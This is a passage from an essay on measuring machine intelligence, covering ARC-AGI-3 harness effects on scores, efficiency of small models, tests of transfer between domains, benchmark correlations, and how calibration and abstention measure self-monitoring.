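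Limited memory was another handicap. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it retained its earlier reasoning and could compress a long history. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes down. The provider adapter, the second harness it used for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also preserves hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

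The choice of harness changed Astra's score more than any setting for how long the model reasoned. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the provider adapter and reasoning turned off, but 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and reasoning at its maximum. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. When both models used the standard harness, the improvement was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large.

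The right score to use for Astra depends on the comparison. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same software. The provider adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who do not forget their reasoning after every move. Any developer can also use the adapter's features for other work, unlike those of a harness built around the games. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness and now reports both scores.

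Astra also needed fewer moves than people. In a run with the provider adapter and maximum reasoning, it beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that AI would still need much more exploration than humans, and therefore more moves, even when it solved a game. It now observes that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

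This result is serious evidence against the view that scaled-up models can only repeat what they have practised. ARC Prize wrote the games and measured how people did before Astra took the test, and the result it published contradicted its own expectation. The human baseline is modest because it is the median of people who finished a level, not the best of them, though it leaves out everyone who failed.

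Practice could still explain part of the score. The public games had been available for months, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper had warned that a developer could train a model on large numbers of imitation games. Outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training data to rule this out. However, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Schema* that Astra, with a basic harness and maximum reasoning, won 19 of the 21 public games in another benchmark, DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. This makes it less likely that Astra had only learned the style of one benchmark, although public games are the easiest to train for.

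The ARC games are also simpler than most situations in which people learn. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. ARC Prize acknowledges this limit and does not claim that Astra is AGI. In December 2024 Chollet proposed a broader criterion: AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single benchmark can show that this has happened, because a new task might always reveal another gap. Critics therefore accuse ARC Prize of moving the goalposts. In its defence, mvakde notes that ARC Prize announced each new version before models had mastered the previous one.

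### Brute force inside the model

The number of moves would be a better measure of learning if a system could search for solutions only by playing. Zeng and colleagues built a harness, Schema, that lets a language model do most of its searching elsewhere:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what each move will do.
2. The harness checks these predictions against every move made so far and reports any errors.
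3. The model searches for a winning sequence inside its own program, which uses no moves in the game.
4. The harness plays the sequence one move at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program did not predict.

With Schema, Claude Fable 5 completed all 25 public games in 57 per cent as many moves as humans. It scored 99.2 per cent, compared with 58.7 per cent in Anthropic's ordinary software for programmers. The researchers also tested a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten hardest games with parts of the harness removed. Removing the check in the fourth step lowered the score from 72.9 to 52.4 per cent, because the model kept following plans after they had proved wrong in the game.

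ARC Prize does not accept scores on public games as evidence of progress towards AGI, because those games are easier and a system's designer may have studied them. But Schema shows how a system can learn from very few moves. It builds an accurate model of the game, then tries out perhaps thousands of possibilities in that model. People also plan in their heads, though they can examine far fewer sequences of moves. The score rewards both kinds of planning in the same way, so it penalises brute force in the game but allows it in the system's own simulation.

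A harness also contains some of its designer's knowledge. Banwait's system, Sarbloh, uses ordinary code to identify objects, enclosed areas and symmetries before the language model sees them. This code supplies facts about geometry that the model would otherwise have to work out. In Chollet's formula, these facts count as prior knowledge, which lowers the intelligence score, but supplying them made a small system far more effective. Sarbloh runs a freely downloadable model on a single GPU, with no internet access and nine hours for the whole test. It scored 16.53 per cent on the hidden competition games, compared with 1.21 per cent for the system that won the competition's first milestone prize.

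### What small systems can do

If intelligence is efficiency, a small model with a moderate score may be more impressive than a large one with a high score. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won the 2025 ARC competition with a model of 4 billion parameters that solved 24 per cent of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents each. Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified at the time, scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle. Its score was about one and a half times as high, at eleven times the price per puzzle.

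NVARC was inexpensive but less efficient in its use of experience, since it trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles. Chollet's formula discounts this kind of preparation, which covers the likely cases in advance. NVARC also used test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters on the examples in each new puzzle before answering.

According to Chollet and colleagues, the much smaller Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and solved 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. It starts with a rough answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to improve the answer, and repeats these steps up to 16 times. mvakde disputes the 7 million figure, saying that the system also trains more than 100 million numbers that represent its inputs. If so, some of its ability may come from looking things up in a large table.

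mvakde's own model is a small transformer that reached 44 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with no repeated refinement of its answers. Training it from scratch and running it took an hour and a half on one graphics card and cost 67 cents. If the card was about as fast as the A100 chip in the previous section, this was at most 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or less than a hundred-thousandth of what GPT-3 took to train. mvakde reported the score without independent checking, but has published the code.

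CompressARC uses even less experience. It starts each puzzle with only 76,000 random parameters and learns from that puzzle alone. It looks for the shortest description of the examples, on the principle that a compact explanation is more likely to capture the real rule. It solved 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes a puzzle on an ordinary graphics card. When mvakde trained the transformer on each puzzle separately, its score also fell to 20 per cent, so more than half of the transformer's success had depended on learning from many puzzles together.

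These systems solve a good share of the puzzles that were once beyond the largest language models, without enormous amounts of compute. But they can only do grid puzzles, so they do not show that compute is unimportant to general intelligence. Their designers also built in helpful assumptions. mvakde's model receives each cell's position in the grid in a form that suits two-dimensional puzzles, and without it the score dropped to 24 per cent. Chollet's definition averages over a range of tasks, so a system that learns one kind of puzzle efficiently may still score badly overall.

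### Which resource should count?

A definition of intelligence based on efficiency has to specify which resources an intelligent system should use sparingly. ARC Prize plots scores against the cost of each task and calls this relationship a key measure of efficiency. People are still more cost-efficient. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They tried about nine games per session, so each attempt cost about $13 to $16 before the bonus. Hiring ten people for a single game would therefore cost at most about $206, and in ARC Prize's tests at least two out of ten people finished each game it kept.

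But prices reflect wages, competition and the cost of chips as well as ability. If the cost of a given level of AI keeps falling tenfold a year, as Altman claimed, Astra's performance would cost less than one successful tester in under a year and a half, even though Astra would be no more intelligent. A scientist trying to define intelligence can therefore largely ignore the price, although a company deciding whether to use a model needs to know it.

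ARC Prize suggests that the brain's energy use is a closer comparison with AI than the tester's fee. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a session takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 0.6 cents a session, or 0.067 cents a game. Astra's $342 is about 500,000 times as much, but this compares a commercial price with the cost of electricity alone. If electricity were only 1 per cent of Astra's price, the ratio would be about 5,000. Training should count too. Powering a brain for the 32 years in Cotra's lifetime anchor would take about 5,600 kilowatt-hours and cost about $1,100 at the same rate.

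Energy is less arbitrary than money, but it depends on the hardware as well as on what the model has learned. Moving the same model to a more efficient chip would raise its score without changing any of its answers. Counting compute avoids this problem because the number of operations stays the same. It would also reverse Altman's rule, because a system that used more compute to reach the same skill would be less intelligent. But it is again difficult to combine training with inference, since there is no obvious way to decide how much of a model's training to count towards a single game.

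The number of moves measures experience, which is the resource that best fits the idea of learning. A person who understands a game after ten moves has learned more from each move than one who needs a hundred, however hard either of them thought. Learning from little experience also matters outside games, since a robot may break something while it experiments, and a scientist may be able to run only a few trials.

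However, ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves made after a game begins. By then, Astra's developers had already trained it, and its human competitors had lived for decades. At a pace that would take 100 lifetimes to get through GPT-3's training text, a person would need about 12,000 lifetimes to get through Qwen3-8B's. Most of that text has little to do with moving coloured shapes, and Chollet's formula includes only relevant experience. But some of it describes games, puzzles and computer programs, and nobody knows how much that helps. Judged by moves alone, Astra learned these games more efficiently than the typical person who finished them, but people may still be far ahead if the relevant part of its training is also counted.

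A fairer contest would limit what a system learns beforehand as well as how many moves it makes. Now that large models have mastered the older puzzles, mvakde proposes something similar for them, which is to ban artificial training data and test how much a system can learn from the thousand or so puzzles that people have written. CompressARC and mvakde's transformer could enter with few changes, but large language models could not, because their developers would have to discard nearly everything they had trained them on.

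## What would show that ability carries over between domains?

Someone who plays the piano usually learns the organ faster than someone who has never played an instrument. Psychologists use the term "transfer" when learning in one domain improves performance, or speeds up learning, in another. Transfer matters to the argument about computing power because it lets a developer add later abilities to a system with less computation than training each one from scratch would take.

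### Breadth without transfer

Breadth is the range of things a system can do, and a system can be broad without transferring any ability from one subject to another. Suppose two developers each want a system that covers ten subjects. One trains ten separate networks, each of which needs 1,000 practice problems to reach 90 per cent in its subject. The other trains a single network on one subject after another, and it needs 1,000 problems to reach 90 per cent in the first subject but only 300 for each of the rest, because it reuses what it has already learned.

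| | Ten separate networks | One shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Score in each of the ten subjects | 90% | 90% |
| Practice problems used | 10,000 | 3,700 |
| Score in an eleventh subject before any practice | 0% | 35% |
| Problems needed to reach 90% in the eleventh | 1,000 | 300 |

Both systems would get the same mark on an exam in the ten subjects. The separate networks cover every subject but transfer nothing between them, and their developer can keep adding subjects as long as it has funding. An examiner could tell the two systems apart only by testing them on an eleventh subject or checking a record of how much practice each had.

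### Holding out a domain

A direct test of transfer from domain A to domain B needs several copies of the same model:

1. Train one copy on A.
2. Train a second copy, the control, for just as long on material unrelated to either domain.
3. Keep B out of the training of both copies, then test them on it. The difference between their scores is the transfer.
4. Train a third copy on B itself, to find out how much improvement was possible.

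Suppose the model scores 30 per cent on B at the start. After training, the control scores 40, the copy trained on A scores 46, and the copy trained on B scores 70. Transfer from A accounts for 6 points, the difference between 46 and 40. Without the control, A would seem to have added 16 points, although 10 of them would have come from any training.

Lee (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, ran an experiment of this kind on two domains with little in common. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step according to a rule about their neighbours, and in Lee's version a neural network supplies the rule. Lee trained language models on 164 million tokens of these patterns, which contain no words, and then on ordinary language. The first stage improved the models' later text prediction by up to 6 per cent. Replacing the patterns with 1.6 billion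 tokens of good-quality text, almost ten times as much, helped less. It is therefore hard to argue that any extra training would have had the same effect, and the result is good evidence of far transfer, or transfer between such different domains. The effect is modest, though, and the largest model had only 3 billion parameters.

Outsiders can almost never run this test on a commercial model. Developers seldom disclose everything in their training data, so nobody else can confirm that B was missing from it. The right control would be the same model trained without A, but developers have little reason to pay for a second large training run. Clues such as Gemini's knowledge of the ARC colours can reveal that a domain was in the training data, but the absence of clues doesn't prove that it wasn't.

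Researchers therefore tend to start with a model that anyone can download and control only a short final stage of its training. This is much cheaper, but the developer may not have disclosed the model's earlier training either, so the model may already have been trained on B even if the final stage leaves it out.

### What the AGI frameworks measure

The best-known frameworks for tracking progress towards AGI measure breadth. Google DeepMind's 2023 scale, Levels of AGI, rates how capable a system is, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and how general it is, so a chess program can be superhuman and still count as narrow.

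*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total score, and 100 per cent means AGI.

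| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

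In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the 57 per cent figure describes AI in 2025.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. A developer could earn those ten points by training on pictures and sound, whether or not anything learned from text helped, so the score doesn't show whether ability carried over. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a high total can also hide a serious gap. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory storage would score 90 per cent, yet it could not retain anything it learned on the job.

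Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, avoid this problem by giving each system a profile of scores instead of a total. Their framework, also from Google DeepMind, has ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. For each faculty, evaluators would compare the system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and work out what percentage of them it outperforms. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real settings, while a system with a marked weakness in one would probably be unable to do some things that most people can.

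So far this is a plan, and the published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say existing benchmarks have large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also ask for private test questions, checked by an independent body. As with the ARC puzzles, private questions would not stop a developer from training on similar ones, so a transfer test has to keep the whole domain out of training.

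### Does learning mathematics help with anything else?

Developers often train reasoning models on mathematics because software can check the answers. If the reasoning carries over, a model trained only on mathematics should also improve at coding, science or planning.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 downloadable reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other domains. To find out why, they trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated correct written solutions from a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, in which it received a reward for each right answer.

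| Test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
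| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but the one that imitated solutions got worse at coding and far worse at following instructions. Much of the gap between the methods therefore comes from how much each made the model forget. Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning disturbs the model less. They measured how far each method shifted the model's internal activity, and on other reasoning tasks the shift was 3.5 for reinforcement learning and 6.7 for imitation. But on tasks that need little reasoning, where imitation did the most harm, the shifts were nearly equal (36.9 and 38.2), so the size of the shift cannot fully explain the gap.

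Some domains benefit much more than others from training in a different domain. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four domains, then tested every copy on all four. The logic problems were about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

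| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on another subject improved performance in mathematics by 71 to 94 per cent as much as training on mathematics did. For logic, the figure was only 5 to 17 per cent. Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model had already seen so much mathematics that almost any training could bring the ability out, but had seen few logic problems or puzzles. They could not check this because they did not have the base model's training data.

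They also tested whether training on one domain first helps a model that later trains on another. In seven of twelve combinations, the model's final score was lower than if it had trained on the second domain alone. The largest gain was 2.5 points, in science after mathematics, and the largest loss was 7.6 points, in logic problems after science. Training on mathematics after science caused an even larger loss in the first domain, cutting the science score from 38.3 to 25.4 per cent.

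In these experiments, software checked every answer used for reinforcement learning. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) also tried training without checkable answers. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics problems and another on 5,000 open-ended chat requests. A separate "reward model", trained on human preferences, scored the chat responses without seeing a correct answer.

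| Test | Base model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Mathematics contests (AIME 2024–2026) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

The two copies did about equally well on MATH500 and on coding, although the mathematics problems included almost no programming. Chat training produced about 60 per cent as much improvement in the contests as mathematics training did. Mathematics training produced less than half as much improvement in conversation as chat training did. But chat requests cover many subjects, and the reward model may have favoured sound reasoning, so some of the apparent transfer from chat to mathematics could be mathematical knowledge that came from the reward.

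### How much of the gain is new ability?

Two of these experiments used the same base model but reported very different starting points. Early in training, Yang and colleagues' copies scored 36 to 42 per cent on MATH500. Yin and colleagues measured 71.6 per cent on the same test for the untrained model, which is higher than any of Yang's copies scored by the end of training. On the science test, which offers four options, the copies started at about 10 per cent, although guessing would score 25. Scores that far below chance suggest that the model often failed to give its answer in a form the software could read. The copy trained on mathematics gained 9 points on the science test but still finished below chance, so its gain may reflect more readable answers rather than better science.

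Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how large this effect can be. Training on mathematics often teaches a model to put its final answer in a marked box, and scoring software often looks there first, so a base model that writes the right answer in an ordinary sentence may get no credit. Lyu compared four base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, with versions of the same models trained further by reinforcement learning, using multiple-choice questions from outside mathematics. With publicly available scoring software, the average gain was 22.5 points. When Lyu re-scored the same responses with software that could also find answers in ordinary text, the gain fell to 4.0 points, so 82 per cent of the original gain came from a change of format.

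The problem does not affect every model. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different method, almost none of the gain came from format. Lyu cites Huan and colleagues among the work that treats such gains as transfer, but did not re-score their models, so nobody can simply subtract 82 per cent from their results. The planning scores Huan and colleagues report look suspicious, though, because both training methods raised a score of 10.7 by more than 50 points.

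*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a similar case. A small model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical claims improved from 13 to 65 per cent on MATH-500, a test it had not been trained for. It had already reached 55 per cent after an imitation stage that taught it the expected answer format. Only the last 10 points came during reinforcement learning, which the researchers credit with the transfer.

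Even a correctly scored gain may come from something the model could already do. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers rewarded a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at random. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any mathematics from them. Models from other families improved little or got worse.

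Researchers disagree about the cause. The Qwen model may have memorised part of the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, while a Llama model managed 3.8 per cent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that a mismatch in the test set-up probably made the untrained model look weaker than it was. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random rewards can reinforce useful behaviour that the prompt already brings out, making a dormant ability easier to use.

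None of this fully explains the results of Yin and colleagues. They examined the errors on MATH500 and found that badly formatted answers had lowered the base model's score by only 1.8 points, while its reasoning errors fell from 26.6 to about 20 per cent after training. On the contests, the trained copies solved more problems than the base model even when each had 32 attempts, which would be surprising if training had only made the model more consistent. One of those contests took place in 2026, after the base model's release, so the model could not have memorised it. But most of the gain in mathematics and coding came within the first 1,000 prompts, which suggests that training partly drew on abilities the model already had.

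A convincing transfer experiment would therefore need the same scoring software for every copy, a second control that receives random rewards, and test questions newer than the model. I would expect such an experiment to show gains smaller than those reported but well above zero.

### Do correlated scores reveal a general ability?

Some researchers look for patterns in the scores of existing models instead of training new ones. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single factor, which he called *g*, explained this. AI models' benchmark scores show the same pattern, more strongly than people's test scores do.

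| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) compare their figure with the 40 to 50 per cent typical of people. They decline to call the factor artificial general intelligence, partly because the benchmarks were too similar to one another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also treats the strength of the factor as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

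Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension also fits its collection of 39 benchmarks well. In a comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones, so the agreement extends well beyond similar subjects. But if scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks still disagree on which of two models is better about one time in four.

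These correlations are very weak evidence of transfer. Suppose the developer of the ten separate networks doubles its spending on every network each year. All ten scores will rise together, and a single factor will explain nearly all the variation between one year's system and the next, even though no network has helped another. Real developers behave a little like this, since they add data and compute for many subjects at once. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations.

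Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to reduce this problem by comparing models from the same period. On four benchmarks, one factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. This could mean that models had begun to specialise, but Krakauer accepts that the later group, with only four models, is too small to confirm it. Shared training data and developers' efforts to do well on known benchmarks could also produce a common factor without any shared skill.

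### Is intelligence a quantity at all?

Mike Brock, who writes Notes from the Circus, accepts that scores on different tests are correlated but denies that this makes intelligence a quantity. He relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued that an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts can be ordered and added, as lengths can. IQ scores only place a person relative to others, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has the same limitation. Diamond is one step above corundum and corundum is one step above topaz, but the difference in hardness between diamond and corundum is much larger than that between corundum and topaz.

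Brock also points out that a common factor need not reflect a common cause. In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues showed that test scores would be correlated if separate abilities helped each other develop, which would be a kind of transfer. The same correlations could come from one general ability, many abilities that support each other, or, in AI, a developer that improves everything at once.

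Brock thinks Legg and Hutter's formula does not solve the problem, because the length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the machine that runs it. Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that changing the machine can reverse the ranking of agents. AIXI, the best possible agent under the original formula, can fall almost to the bottom, and an agent that does nothing can come close to the top.

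This is a strong objection to Altman's talk of "linearly increasing intelligence", which assumes that equal steps on a scale represent equal amounts of intelligence. It also applies to the ability scores that Ho and colleagues calculated. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the intervals on such an index depend on its designers' assumptions. Forecasters can still use the index to predict results on the next benchmark, because that doesn't require it to measure amounts of anything.

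Transfer can be measured whether or not intelligence is a quantity. An experimenter can count how many practice problems a model needs in domain B and how many fewer it needs after training on domain A. These counts can be ordered and added, so they pass Michell's test, and a reduction of 700 problems is twice a reduction of 350. But each result describes only one pair of domains, and combining many pairs into a single score would raise Brock's objection again.

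### Does reasoning stop where knowledge and feedback run out?

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, today's reasoning models can automate any domain where the underlying model has enough knowledge and gets exact feedback on whether its answers are correct. ARC Prize concludes that the models' reasoning, unlike human reasoning, depends on their knowledge of the domain. If so, abilities would carry over only to subjects the models already know.

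The condition about knowledge has some support. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, mathematics improved after any kind of training, while logic and puzzles improved substantially only after training on the same domain. This could be because the base model knew a lot of mathematics and had seen few puzzles, or because the puzzles were too hard for a model with 4 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games is evidence against the condition, unless its developers had trained it on imitations of them.

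Exact feedback is probably not necessary. Chat has no correct answers, yet the copy that Yin and colleagues trained on chat improved from 4.3 to 61.2 per cent in conversation, and did about as well at coding as the copy trained on mathematics with checkable answers. The chat copy's feedback came from a reward model that imitates human preferences. The experiment did not test fields where people cannot easily recognise a good answer, such as long-term research planning, and this kind of feedback may not be enough there.

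The contrast with people is too sharp. Burnell and colleagues note that a task's structure can affect human scores as well as those of AI systems, so people do not reason equally well about everything either. ARC Prize's claim also needs a definition of "sufficient" knowledge that does not depend on the outcome. Otherwise, its supporters could explain any result by saying that the model knew enough or too little. Researchers could avoid this by using a model with public training data, counting how often each domain appears in the data, and predicting transfer from those counts before they test for it.

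### Does scale produce only "broader narrow intelligence"?

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that scaling turns narrow intelligence into "broader narrow intelligence". He thinks a bridge to general intelligence must cover many tasks, adapt to new ones without human help, and change its own structure to suit a problem. He calls scale "triumphant" on coverage, considers its record on adaptation mixed because people still choose the prompts and training settings, and says it has contributed almost nothing to structural change. For example, a large transformer remains a transformer even when a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, would suit the problem better.

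If "broader narrow intelligence" means ability in many domains with no transfer between them, the evidence is against that description. Training on wordless patterns helped Lee's models with language, and training on mathematics made models better at programming. The transfer was partial, and training in one domain sometimes hurt performance in another, but a collection of separate narrow systems would show no transfer.

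Kriuk instead defines adaptive intelligence by how few settings people have to choose for a system that performs well on a wide range of tasks. This is a useful measure of independence from engineers, but it would not detect transfer. If software chose every setting for the ten separate networks, they would fully meet his definition and still learn each subject from scratch.

The demand for structural change is also hard to justify. A person who needs a decision tree can draw one on paper without needing a different brain. Similarly, a language model can write a program and run it, as models did with the Schema harness when they built simulations of unfamiliar games. Kriuk would have to show that changing the network achieves something that writing a program cannot.

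His claim about scale could be tested by removing one subject, such as chemistry, from the training data of a small, a medium and a large model. Researchers would then count how many chemistry problems each model had to train on to reach the same score, and compare those counts with the counts for models of the same sizes trained only on chemistry. If the advantage from learning other subjects grew with model size, scale would be increasing transfer as well as breadth. If the advantage stayed the same while larger models covered more subjects, "broader narrow intelligence" would be a fair description.

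## What would reflective reasoning require?

A system that learns quickly and transfers what it has learned can still be wrong without noticing. A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis can order another test or call a specialist, but only if she realises she is unsure. Psychologists call this ability metacognition. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) traces the term to John Flavell, who used it in 1979 for "cognition about cognition".

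Reflective reasoning, in this sense, consists of monitoring and control. Monitoring means knowing what one knows and noticing errors. Control means acting on this, for example by checking the answer, changing method, asking for help or stopping. *Position: Artificial Intelligence Needs Meta Intelligence* (Chuprov, Lange and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar division from psychology, which separates processes such as perceiving and planning from the processes that assess them. Conway-Smith uses "metacognitive control" more narrowly, for cases in which the goal is itself a mental state, such as steadier attention. The broader meaning suits AI better, since most people want a system to control its reasoning so that it gives better answers.

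Reflective reasoning is different from reasoning at length. A model can write thousands of words of working without questioning its method, while a reply of "I don't know" may reflect excellent self-monitoring. Reflective reasoning is also different from consciousness. Ackerman (2025) points out in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* that self-awareness is not necessarily the same as having subjective experiences, although the two occur together in people. A system could therefore pass every test in this section without having subjective experiences.

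### How to score monitoring

Researchers can measure monitoring by getting a model to attach a probability to each answer and comparing those probabilities with the results. Three measures are common:

- Calibration error is the gap between confidence and the actual rate of being right. Researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.
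- The Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.
- The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that confidence gives no clue.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A gets 90 right and is 90 per cent confident in every answer. Model B gets 60 right. It is 90 per cent confident in 60 of its answers, of which 54 are right, and 15 per cent confident in the other 40, of which 6 are right.

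| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 60 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.105 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. A has a slightly better Brier score, because that score depends on accuracy as well as monitoring. Only the AUC shows that B's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones much better than A's does.

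In practice, B's monitoring can make up for its 30-point gap in accuracy. If an expert has time to review 40 answers, she can take the 40 that B flagged as uncertain and fix 34 errors, which leaves 94 right answers. With A she has to choose at random, so she would fix about four of the ten errors and also end up with about 94.

Calibration error can also fall without any improvement in monitoring. If A had claimed to be 100 per cent confident every time, its calibration error would have been 10 points. Lowering every claim to 90 per cent would remove the error without helping anyone find a mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) makes this objection to temperature scaling, a method that adjusts a finished model's confidence. It adds that a model can become more reliable by lowering its confidence on questions that look difficult, which requires no self-knowledge.

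### From self-knowledge to self-correction

Ackerman traces this line of research back at least to a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, which compared the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. Ackerman considers accurate probabilities a rudimentary form of self-knowledge, because a model can produce them without ever using them to make a decision. Later researchers found that larger models trained on human feedback could also state their certainty in words fairly accurately.

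Correcting an error takes more than doubting an answer. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models asked to review their reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve it and sometimes made it worse. Later results have been more favourable. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, cites several studies in which prompts to reflect notably improved models' reasoning.

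These findings can both be true, because a prompt to reflect may improve a model's first answer even if the model cannot identify afterwards which answers to change. The source of the feedback also matters. The Schema harness helped models correct their plans for the ARC games, but the game showed when a prediction had failed. A model working on a proof or a medical question may have no such check.

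### Knowing when not to answer

AA-Omniscience tests whether a model declines to answer when it does not know something. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The model has no search engine and is told to answer only if it is confident. A second model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

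index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The index runs from −100 to +100. Before scaling, a model with a 70 per cent chance of being right gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. It should therefore answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50 per cent. To do this well, it needs monitoring to estimate that chance and control to abstain when it is too low.

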